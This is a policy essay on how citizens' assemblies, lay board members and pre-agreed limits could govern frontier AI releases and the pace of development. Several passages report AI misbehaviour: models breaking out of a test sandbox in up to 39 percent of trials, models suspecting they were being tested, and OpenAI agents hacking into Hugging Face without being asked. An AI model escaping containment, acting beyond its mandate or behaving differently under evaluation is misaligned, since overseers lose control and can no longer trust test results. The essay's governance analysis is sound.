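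The companies' models would also write the draft. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 models with survey answers from 88 countries and found that some of the models were more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. She suggests having several models debate the draft so that their disagreements are recorded, though a few laboratories would still control all of them. As another safeguard, the UN or a group of universities could write the questions that the companies put to users.

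She gives no budget. France's climate convention cost €6.7 million for 150 people. If 50 countries each held an assembly at half that price, the national stage would cost about €170 million. Fifty governments could afford that, but getting them to agree to it would be harder.

### Five templates

In September 2024, Connected by Data, which had run the People's Panel on AI, published five templates for involving citizens around the world in discussions of AI. Landemore's plan combines several of them.

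| Template | How it works | A similar process |
|---|---|---|
| Review of summits and scientific reports | Citizens follow an official event or report, question experts and publish their own view | People's Panel on AI, 2023 |
| Independent global assembly | People chosen by lottery from across the world deliberate together | Global Assembly on climate, 2021 |
| Distributed dialogues | Communities run their own discussions with a shared toolkit, and organisers combine the results | Discussions in English schools, 2025 |
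| Collective intelligence through technology | Large numbers of people comment and vote online | Global Dialogues, since 2024 |
| AI added to other processes | An assembly on another subject includes a session on AI | EU panel on democratic resilience |

A campaign group could start any of these without permission from a government or company, but for the same reason nobody would have to follow the result. The distributed model has the best record of influence so far. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) describes a project that Davies's organisation, Connected by Data, carried out for Britain's Department for Education. Teachers used a toolkit to run classroom discussions over six weeks with more than 1,000 students, many of whom stressed the importance of their relationships with teachers. Davies says the project changed the government's standards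 for generative AI in schools. Unlike a global assembly, it had a government department waiting for its findings.

Global assemblies have been tried on climate change. In 2021 organisers chose 100 locations by a population-weighted lottery, and local organisations found candidates near each one. The members wrote a declaration and presented it at that year's UN climate conference. Internazionale's *Come governare le ia* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, praised the initiative but that the declaration had no effect, which the article attributes to politicians. A second assembly of 100 people, linked to the COP30 climate conference, spent more than 40 hours learning about its subject. A global assembly on AI had reached the stage of a fundraising plan by 2026, according to Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26*.

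DemNext, Chwalisz's organisation, objects that no public authority "with teeth" exists at the global level. It would set up assemblies where communities use AI and a council or ministry can act on the advice. This makes sense for a school or a county, but no local authority can decide whether a company on another continent releases a model.

### The Citizens' Track in Geneva

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to link local assemblies to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a series of meetings created by the General Assembly, where every government has an equal seat. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN this week* (2026), the campaign published its white paper on July 6, 2026, as the first Dialogue opened in Geneva.

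Communities would hold their own assemblies on AI and send their conclusions into the UN process through "docking points", which are fixed places for public input, such as a chance to influence the agenda or a slot at the meeting. Davies also asked the UN to track how public input had shaped the discussion and to report back to the people who gave it. Governments could still ignore the advice, but it would be harder to do so unnoticed.

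The white paper's evidence comes from a case book of more than 80 participatory processes on AI over five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. The case book shows that people will take part, but it provides less evidence about whether they influence decisions, since most of the processes it could draw on had no binding mandate.

The campaign had an official side event at the first Dialogue and an exhibition stand at the AI for Good summit that week, but it left without funding. Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026), written at the end of July, describes a campaign that had no dedicated budget and hoped to see hundreds of community assemblies before the next Dialogue. Its seed funding had come from the university, Switzerland's foreign ministry, the funder AI Collaborative and a network of researchers, and much of the work was unpaid.

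Others in Geneva agreed with this assessment. Discussion groups at a meeting held after the Dialogue concluded that UN processes had created places to talk but had not shown how outside input shaped the results, according to a report by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, rights groups and academics. One of the Dialogue's co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador, urged her successors to include the missing voices next time, according to the Global Network Initiative.

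The UN also launched a separate AI for Good commission that week. Its more than 40 members included heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but nobody from civil society or universities. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, quotes General Assembly president Annalena Baerbock calling agreement among 193 member states "almost impossible". Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, writes that the United States and China were reluctant to make collective commitments.

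Linking the campaign to the Dialogue will achieve little if the Dialogue decides nothing. In *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*, the Global Network Initiative complains that the Dialogue's purpose is still unclear, and expects the second one in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue may still influence later UN negotiations, so the campaign's best chance is to connect with it early, while governments are deciding what it is for.

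The Dialogue also hears from a narrow group, since people who write to the UN are not typical of the public. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that the Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. In *After Geneva, AI Governance Must Confront the Trust Deficit*, Chagas (2026) points out that the Dialogue does not naturally reach Brazil's quilombos, communities founded by descendants of enslaved people, where residents associate AI with surveillance. She recommends working through trained local people who already help their neighbours get online. Community assemblies could recruit through them.

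### Standing assemblies

A standing assembly could set its own agenda, whereas a one-off assembly depends on somebody to convene it and choose its question. The best working example is outside AI, in Belgium's German-speaking region. In 2019 the region's parliament created a permanent council of 24 citizens who have already served in an assembly. The council chooses subjects and can convene up to three new assemblies a year, with members drawn by lottery. Parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations and explain any it rejects. Council members serve for 18 months, and a third of them leave every six months, which limits the time a lobbyist has to cultivate them.

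A legislature could attach a similar body to an AI regulator. Belgium's foreign ministry limited its citizen panel to asking how AI should develop, but members of this body could choose to ask whether it should. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) mentions a Belgian proposal for a permanent assembly that could decide whether to send a measure to a referendum. That would partly answer Lafont's objection to mini-publics, since members chosen by lottery would control the question but all voters would decide it.

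The same model could work inside a company. In 2021 the technologist Aviv Ovadya proposed that social media platforms hand contested policies to assemblies chosen by lottery. In *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), Ovadya, Redman and colleagues extend the idea to AI with a scale of "Democracy Levels", which an organisation can use to see how far it has moved towards democratic decisions and what its next step would be. They think democracy matters most in decisions that affect society as a whole. They describe Meta's forums and Anthropic's public constitution as promising first steps.

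*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) places authority over model constitutions in public institutions, because a company that creates an assembly can also close it. It proposes that the public help write the documents that govern training, and lists bodies that could do the rest, including a public body to interpret the principles in particular cases and a regulator to make developers train their models on them. The paper acknowledges that other designs might work. This one would require a law governing how companies train their models, which would give the government influence over what chatbots tell its citizens.

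### Seats inside the company

Lay people could also sit on the bodies that already run AI companies. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a paper on releasing powerful models for anyone to download, suggests more democratic company structures as an option alongside assemblies and online platforms. It notes that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. This legal form gives directors clearer grounds to put the public's interests ahead of shareholders' returns, but it doesn't require a company to involve the public.

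Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect members of its board and choose their own successors. The trust would be a natural place for lay members, because it already has power over the board and only the method of choosing trustees would have to change. A union, a patients' group or a lottery could choose some of them.

Other fields have tried versions of this. German companies with more than 2,000 employees give workers' representatives half the seats on their supervisory boards, but the chair, whom shareholders in effect choose, can break a tie. US federal guidelines on genetic engineering require research institutions to have a biosafety committee with at least five members, two of whom must come from outside the institution and represent the surrounding community. But the institution appoints them, so it can avoid people likely to raise objections.

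The voting rules for lay directors matter more than how many there are. On a board of nine, two lay directors lose every vote on which the other seven agree, though they can still read internal documents, ask questions and resign in public. If the company's rules required at least one lay vote to release a dangerous model, the two could together veto the release. Appointing lay directors is the cheapest design, since it needs only a few salaries, some training and independent advisers. It also puts a heavy burden on very few people, who would spend years among executives and might come to think like them.

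### Rose's council and Tang's division of labour

Rose proposes representative AI governance, in which citizens set priorities and experts carry them out. He suggests a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that could move the public from giving input to exercising oversight. He cites Meta's Oversight Board as proof that an independent body can settle questions a company struggles with. But experts lead that board, and Rose doesn't say who would sit on the council, how they would be chosen or whether they could overrule a company, so the council's role could be anywhere from being consulted to making the decisions.

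Rose also cites Tang's finding that Taiwan's innovations raised trust in government from 9 percent in 2014 to 70 percent in 2020. Taiwan elected a different president in between, and its early handling of the pandemic was popular, so the new forms of participation probably explain only part of the increase.

In a speech archived on SayIt, Tang described how the 2024 poll worked. The government sent the text messages from 111, a number people knew was official. Thousands volunteered, and AI facilitators ran the discussions in 45 online rooms of about ten people each. A ministry could repeat this in a few weeks at modest cost. Tang told OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, in a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, that global deliberation should run at several levels at once, with assemblies of randomly selected people as one of three methods.

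Tang has more recently addressed which decisions need strict controls. SayIt's *2026-08-29 Platform Originals* (2026) records a talk on "reverse alignment", the idea of designing institutions so that people can understand, question, modify, repair or leave AI systems. People would experiment freely where they can undo a mistake, and face stricter tests and accountability where they can't. AI also makes some changes easier. For example, someone who needs better captioning software can now ask an AI agent to build it overnight instead of waiting for an engineer.

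One useful way to match institutions to decisions is by how easily the decisions can be reversed. A company can reverse a change in a chatbot's tone the next day, so comments and surveys may be enough. It can't recall a model that people have downloaded to their own computers, so releasing one justifies a slower process with more power. Many cases fall in between. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't undo an attack that someone has already carried out with it.

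### The designs compared

| Design | Who convenes it | Who takes part | What it may decide | What the result binds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot consultation | AI companies | Any user who answers | A first draft of principles | Nothing | Low per person, paid by the companies |
| Live online deliberation | AI companies, on Meta's model | Small groups of citizens | A revised draft | Nothing | Recruitment, translation and AI facilitators |
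| National assemblies, then a global one | Governments and the UN | Citizens, by lottery | Whether to ratify, amend or replace the draft | No state legally, though a referendum may bind its own | The highest, with assemblies in many countries |
| Independent global assembly | Campaign groups | About 100 people, by lottery | Its own recommendations | Nothing | Translation and local recruiters, not yet funded |
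| Citizens' Track | A coalition, with the UN as host | Community assemblies | Advice to the Global Dialogue | UN would report how it used the advice | No dedicated budget in July 2026 |
| Assembly attached to a regulator | A legislature | Citizens, by lottery, in rotation | Rules, or questions for a referendum | Whatever the law provides | Permanent staff and payments to members |
| Assembly attached to a company | The company | Users or the affected public, by lottery | Policies the company refers to it | Only what the company has promised | Similar, but the company pays |
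| Lay seats on a board or trust | The company, or a law | A few lay or community members | Anything before the board | The company, if lay votes can block | A few salaries and advisers |
| People's Constitutional AI Council | Not specified | Not specified | Oversight of AI companies | Not specified | Not specified |
| Taiwan's online assembly | A ministry | About 450 citizens, by lottery | Priorities on one issue | Nothing until parliament acts | Modest |

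Of these designs, only a regulator's assembly, a company's assembly and lay seats could give the public more than an advisory role. None of the three has yet been built for frontier AI. The global designs include more of the affected public, but nobody would have to follow their conclusions.

### One release decision, two designs

Suppose a company finds that its new model can break into poorly protected hospital networks without expert help. Its testers put the chance of a major attack on hospitals in the coming year at 2 percent. They estimate that releasing the model to everyone would raise the chance to 3 percent, and that releasing it only to 200 vetted security firms would raise it to 2.2 percent. They expect a rival to release a similar model in four months.

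In one design, three of the company's nine directors are laypeople. The chief executive argues that the rival's model will soon bring the risk to 3 percent anyway, so a general release now adds one percentage point for only four months, or about a third of a point over the year. Hospitals could also use the model to find their own weaknesses. The lay directors prefer to release it only to the vetted firms and lose six to three. They would win if the company's rules required a lay vote for a general release.

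In the other design, a standing assembly attached to a regulator decided the previous year that no company may generally release a model that raises the chance of a major attack by more than 20%. The assembly refused to make an exception for what rivals might do, because every company could then use a rival as its excuse. General release would raise the chance by 50%, so the regulator forbids it, but it allows release to the vetted firms, which would raise the chance by 10%. The rule also stops the rival from releasing to everyone four months later, which removes the chief executive's best argument.

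The assembly's rule also has limits. If the rival is in another country, the regulator may be unable to stop it, and the rival's customers could still attack the same hospitals. The trade-off would then be closer to the one the board considered.

A lay director with a veto would do better than the assembly if the new ability were instead persuading lonely people to hand over their savings. The assembly's rule covers attacks on computer systems but not this kind of persuasion, so the regulator would have no grounds to act until the assembly met again. A lay director who works as a debt adviser could recognise the danger at the next board meeting and veto the release. The assembly's rule has the advantage of treating all companies alike, but a director can respond to dangers nobody expected. A country could adopt both designs and also have the assembly agree limits for emergencies in advance.

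### Countries without free debate

A global lottery weighted by population would give people in China about 17 of 100 seats and people in the United States four. Roughly two in five people live in countries that Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, rates as not free. Excluding them would shut out many of the people most exposed to AI surveillance by their own governments, but if they take part, they may not be able to say what they think.

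The chatbot consultation would have trouble reaching people in mainland China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots. Chinese companies would have to ask the questions there, under the supervision of the Chinese state. Landemore does appeal to technology leaders in China to join. At the UN, elected and unelected governments alike speak for their people, so an equal seat for every government doesn't give dissidents any representation.

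Organisers have nevertheless run deliberations on AI in such countries. Stanford's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* covers a forum with representative samples from Turkey, Saudi Arabia, India, Nigeria and South Africa. Participants were less comfortable with AI agents completing tasks on their own if they couldn't see what the agents were doing. People in Riyadh can probably discuss that honestly, but they would find it harder to speak honestly about police use of facial recognition.

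Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people hide their views. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so they don't reveal their view on any one of them. If the first half agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, about 60 percent agree with the sensitive statement. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) used this method in China. About 90 percent of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but the estimate from list experiments was between 50 and 70 percent.

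Organisers of a global assembly could put a few list questions to a larger sample in each country. If the answers differed widely from what that country's members said aloud, readers of the final report would know to treat the members' statements with caution. Exiles could give evidence on subjects that people at home can't discuss, but they shouldn't fill their country's seats, because they are unlikely to resemble the people who stayed.

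### Why would a company accept a binding result?

Companies have made binding promises to the public before, but a promise to follow a public vote does not constrain a company if the turnout threshold is unreachable. In 2009 Facebook told its users that they could vote on changes to its policies and that the result would bind the company if 30 percent of active users took part. In November 2012 it proposed to end the votes, among other changes. About 669,000 people voted the next month, and 88 percent of them chose to keep the existing rules. The threshold was about 300 million, so Facebook treated the vote as advice and made the changes.

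The company, now called Meta, kept a better promise with its Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, and it initially put $130 million into a trust so that it could not easily cut off the board's funding. Meta had a reason to give up this power, because every ruling on a controversial post made enemies. But the board's advice on general policy, which affects the business much more, isn't binding.

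Competition gives AI companies a stronger reason. Suppose two companies must each choose whether to release a dangerous model or wait, and score the outcomes as follows.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 3 | 1 |
| Company releases | 4 | 2 |

Each company scores higher by releasing, whatever its rival does, so both release and each gets 2. If a rule made both wait, each would get 3. A company should therefore welcome a rule that also binds its rivals, but refuse one that binds it alone, which would leave it with 1. It could sign a commitment that takes effect only once its main competitors have signed the same one, much as a treaty comes into force after enough countries ratify it.

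This explains why some laboratory leaders were calling for outside limits in the autumn of 2026, but it doesn't show that they want the public to set them. A company may prefer a regulator whose staff it knows to an assembly whose members it can't predict.

A company may also have no choice about public deliberation. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, worried about genetic engineering at Harvard and MIT, halted some of the research and appointed a board of local residents to study it. After months of hearings, the residents recommended letting the work continue under stricter safeguards than the federal government required, and the council made their main proposals law in 1977. Many biotechnology companies later moved to Cambridge. The universities were probably the main attraction, but clear rules may have helped by letting companies know in advance what the city would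 allow. Rose similarly calls public anger at AI a commercial risk for companies, and he thinks people will accept trade-offs more readily if they helped to make them.

### Can a text without legal force gain weight?

Landemore hopes her global constitution for AI will gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, though she doesn't expect it to be legally binding. Courts can't enforce the Declaration on its own, but governments invoke it and campaigners cite it against them. She admits that many signatories violate the Declaration daily.

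The Universal Declaration of Human Rights had advantages that a text from chatbot users or a citizens' assembly would lack. Government representatives drafted it, and the UN General Assembly adopted it in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. A state that violated it was therefore going against a text it had voted for, or at least one adopted by a body it belonged to. Governments later turned much of its content into two treaties, which came into force in 1976. Since 2008 the UN has also regularly reviewed every member state's human rights record, using the Declaration as one of the standards. Guterres praised the 2021 climate assembly's declaration, but it had no government vote, treaties or regular reviews behind it.

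The slow pace is a problem for Landemore's argument. She wants to begin with chatbots because there may be only months or a few years to act, but a norm that took 28 years to become a treaty would arrive far too late. She hopes penalties would speed things up, because countries that refused to take part would lose access to joint safety research, favourable supplies of chips and computing power, and diplomatic credibility. That threat could work on a medium-sized country, but it is much weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips that others would have to withhold.

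A quicker option would be to copy the reporting system before the full text exists. At the 2027 Dialogue, governments could agree to report every year on a few principles that the assemblies had endorsed, such as human control over lethal weapons. Each report would give campaigners and opposition parties something to quote, and in countries with elections, a government that declined to report would have to explain why to its voters.

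## Can the public deliberate about decisions that are fast, secret or dangerous to discuss?

Most of the proposed institutions would take months to reach a conclusion, and their members would learn and argue in the open. Decisions about frontier AI often have to be made faster and less openly. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, the relevant facts may be trade secrets or useful to attackers, and rivals can keep working while one side consults the public.

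### The calendar of one release

In the OECD's data on deliberative processes from 1986 to 2019, members met for an average of 3.7 full days, spread over 6.6 weeks. Of the processes with recorded preparation times, 48 percent needed at least 12 weeks before the first meeting, and 98 percent needed at least five. There is little room to shorten the meetings themselves. *What does the standard say?*, from Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, puts the minimum for a citizens' assembly at 30 hours over four days.

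Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026). For an assembly to report by that day, organisers would have had to start preparing on July 2 if they needed 12 weeks, or on August 20 if they needed five. In July, Anthropic probably couldn't have told them what the finished model would be able to do. A briefing written then would also have gone out of date before anyone read it, because the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in August.

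The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But these outside bodies are specialists with staff already in place.

Secrecy would be a problem even with unlimited time. Mythos 5.2 is the version with looser safeguards, which Anthropic offers mainly to vetted organisations. In one test it rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 software flaws that were already public. Citizens could safely discuss those, but the flaws that matter most for a release decision are the ones nobody has fixed yet. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that other frontier models had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Any example shown to citizens would be something an attacker could use.

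Asking the public a question can reveal sensitive information. A company that consults the public about a new ability tells its competitors that the ability is possible, which may be the most useful thing they could learn.

### Deciding on limits instead of releases

The value judgements behind a release usually outlast the model. Fable 5.2, the widely available version, blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 and said the safeguards were just as robust. Someone must still decide how many honest biologists a company should turn away to stop one dangerous user. That question returns with every version, so an assembly could spend four months on it once, and the company could then apply the answer to each release.

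Experts and campaigners already work on limits of this kind. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a campaign for AI "red lines" that the organisation helped present at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, similarly defines slowing down, or "pacing the frontier", as controlling when anyone develops AI above a specified level of capability.

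Turning a limit into a test is difficult. Suppose an assembly had barred companies from releasing any model that breaks out of its test environment in more than 5 percent of trials. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computer system) and counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Went outside the sandbox | Under a 5 percent limit |
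|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | Fails |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | Fails |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | Fails |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | Passes |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | Passes |

With 1,800 trials, the margin of error around 5 percent is about one percentage point, and Sonnet 5.5 fails by less than that. An assembly could ask for a safety margin to account for this, but it would have more trouble with the design of the test. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, and a stronger sandbox or easier tasks would have produced lower figures for every model. The test's designers therefore have a lot of control over what the citizens' 5 percent means.

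Low scores may also mislead. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A company that had to meet a fixed limit would also have a reason to train its models for that test. Citizens could instead state the limit as a harm they won't accept and let independent evaluators change the tests as models change. That would return discretion to the experts, though they would at least have to explain each year how their tests served the limit.

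### Emergency powers with boundaries

Limits agreed in advance can also bind officials who have to act within hours. Citizens are poorly placed to diagnose a technical incident, but they can decide beforehand what officials may do about one and judge afterwards whether the officials kept to those limits.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. METR's investigation is dated August 26, so even specialists took weeks to publish a full account. An assembly could not have worked out what was happening at the time, but it could have decided a year earlier that a regulator may order a company to switch off such agents for 14 days, that the regulator must publish its reasons within a month, and that only parliament can extend the order. A new assembly could then have spent the autumn reviewing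 how the regulator used its power.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the officials bound by the limit usually interpret it. The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end military hostilities after 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration continued air operations over Libya past the deadline, arguing that they did not amount to "hostilities" under the law. An AI regulator under pressure could similarly decide that an incident was not an emergency, or that a third 14-day order was not an extension of the second. It would help to let someone else, such as a court or an outside evaluator, decide when the time limit starts and ends.

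Rules also cover only the dangers their drafters imagined, as we saw with the model that could talk lonely people out of their savings. A general clause letting officials act against "any comparable danger" would cover unforeseen dangers, but it would also give officials most of the power the limits were meant to control.

### Panels that are already trained

A permanent panel would save the most time, because preparation takes longer than the meetings. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation that the British government establish a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. *How to use citizens' assemblies permanently*, by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for more direct democracy, argues that permanent bodies are also cheaper because nobody has to start from scratch each time.

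If a trained panel needed one week's notice and then met over two consecutive weekends, it could report in a little over two weeks, instead of the 18 or 19 weeks that a new assembly often takes. Existing bodies can move even faster. Because their administrative committee already existed, the US Catholic bishops were able to set up their AI task force four days after Amodei called for a slowdown.

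Speed would change who takes part. Retired people and those who control their own hours can give up two weekends at a week's notice much more easily than a nurse on shifts or a single parent. Organisers could train 200 people in advance and draw 25 of them for each case, with paid leave protected by law, as it is for jury service in many countries. But all 200 would have to keep learning, because members who finished their training in the spring of 2026 would have known nothing about the attack on Hugging Face. The more they learned, the less they would resemble the wider public, and Lafont thinks they can't speak for that public.

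### Lay members who can see the secrets

Courts and research institutions already let lay people see confidential material. In American trials that involve classified evidence, jurors don't need a security clearance. The judge can replace the most sensitive documents with summaries and order the jurors not to reveal the rest. Research ethics committees meet in private. US federal rules require each committee to have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Researchers can't begin a study under a committee's authority without its approval.

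A company could show a panel what a frontier model can do without showing how to do it. To decide whether everyone should have access to Mythos 5.2, the panel's members would need to know how often it finds flaws in hospital software and how quickly hospitals repair them, but they wouldn't need to see the flaws. If the panel could refuse approval, as an ethics committee can, it would have more influence than outside reviewers, who can see a company's secrets but can't stop a release.

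Secrecy limits the panel's size, however. If each member has a 1 percent chance of accidentally revealing something, the chance of a leak is about 5 percent with five members, 22 percent with 25, and 87 percent with 200. A panel small enough to keep a secret is too small to represent a country, and its members cannot consult anyone outside it. In theory, each member could use an AI agent that studied the secret material and passed on only its conclusions, but the member would then have to trust the agent as well as the company.

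The panel would also depend on whoever wrote the summaries, and unlike a jury, it would not see an opposing side's case. Anthropic's public and private accounts of how fast its research was accelerating differed in important ways. A panel would need its own technical adviser who could read the original documents and did not work for the company.

The public could not check the panel's reasoning, so Lafont's objection to blind deference would apply even more strongly than it does to an open assembly. The panel could publish its votes and as many of its reasons as possible, then release the rest after a fixed period. A software flaw usually stops being dangerous once people have fixed it, so a delay of a year or two might be enough for many cybersecurity decisions, but it would not be enough for decisions about a method of making a pathogen more dangerous.

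The current American arrangement includes no such panel. President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September that provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The signatories could add lay members to the board committees responsible for that oversight without a new law.

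### Slowing down so that the public can catch up

All these methods fit deliberation to the speed of AI development. The alternative is to slow development down. In January 2026 Amodei still believed this was impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). By September 12 he had changed his mind. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI was increasingly building its own successors, and more capable agents behaving like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage.

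Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with him the same day, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct. More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government for regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He wanted to use most of that time to make models safer, but he also wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that slowing down would allow more time for public deliberation. A year would be long enough to hold two ordinary assemblies in a row and leave governments several months to respond.

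But extra time alone doesn't create an assembly. Fable 5.2 came out 58 days after Amodei's essay. This didn't contradict the essay, which asks companies to take adequate time over safety, not to stop training models. But an assembly convened the day the essay was published, with 12 weeks of preparation, would have first met on December 5, almost four weeks after the release.

Amodei's plan could even leave citizens less to decide. Because laws take time, he wants companies to set common standards voluntarily in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If they succeed, the standards will exist before any assembly meets, and Pope Leo objected to that order of events. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators,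 speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. The public would be represented by the elected legislators who would have to pass such a law, but none of the five elements is public deliberation.

A law could forbid the release of any model above a set capability level until a citizens' panel has reported or eight weeks have passed, whichever comes first. Companies would know the longest possible delay, and the panel would know that someone was waiting for its answer.

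### What delay costs, and who pays

Amodei writes in his essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, a personal example of the harm delay can do. An assembly on the pace of AI should hear from patients waiting for cures as well as from people a reckless release would harm.

Smaller companies fear that a freeze would hurt them too. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy, a scientist at an AI institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the leading models. He argues that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal deal to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026)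 accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but observes that each of his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which is currently winning the race. This is a good argument against letting the companies decide the pace, but a weaker one against slowing down, since a legislature or an assembly could choose terms that the companies would not have chosen.

A limit based on capability would answer part of Bellamy's objection, because it would hold back only the companies that had reached it and let the others catch up. But it would strengthen the other main objection, that China would catch up too. US House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

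Chinese advisers have given him some support. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum on December 2 that "development is paramount". Experts quoted in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, read the American calls as an attempt to contain China. These are public negotiating positions, so they don't show what Beijing would accept in private. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, wants the two governments to negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models. Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, and insists that any agreement be either verifiable or limited enough that cheating would not be militarily decisive.

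The objection about rivals is much stronger against a long halt than against a short consultation. If a company with a six-month lead stopped all work for the 18 or 19 weeks that a new assembly often takes, it would lose about 70 percent of that lead. If it stopped for two weeks while a standing panel prepared its report, it would lose about 8 percent. The actual loss would be smaller still, because the company could keep developing its next model while the panel discussed the current one. Most rivals would gain some customers from the wait but little technical ground.

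### Which decisions suit which method

Deliberation on a particular case works when the convener can wait and members can discuss most of the facts openly. Rules set in advance work better for decisions that recur quickly but raise the same question of values each time. Some decisions suit neither approach.

| Decision | Method that fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What a model constitution should contain | Case by case | The text is public, and a company can take months to revise it |
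| How a school, hospital or county uses AI | Case by case | The local body can wait, and few of the facts are secret |
| Whether to let anyone download a powerful model | Case by case, with a confidential panel if needed | Nobody can undo the release, so a delay of weeks is a small price |
| Whether to release an ordinary new version | Rules set in advance | Versions appear faster than assemblies can meet |
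| Who may use a restricted model such as Mythos 5.2 | Rules set in advance | The same criteria can apply to every version |
| When officials may shut a system down | Rules set in advance, with a review afterwards | Officials may have only hours |
| How to respond to a danger nobody foresaw | Neither | No rule covers it, and there is no time to meet |
| How a company uses unreleased models internally | Neither, at present | Outsiders often don't know that there is a decision to make |
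| How fast rival countries develop AI | Neither | No assembly's decision would bind a foreign government |

The decisions in the last three rows are hard to deliberate about for different reasons, so they need different remedies. Citizens can judge the response to an unforeseen danger only afterwards, and then write a better rule for the next one. Internal use would move up the table if a law required companies to tell a regulator before using a model above a certain capability level for their own research. The pace of development depends on negotiations between governments, above all those of the United States and China. American citizens could deliberate about which terms their negotiators should accept, but Chinese citizens would find this much harder.
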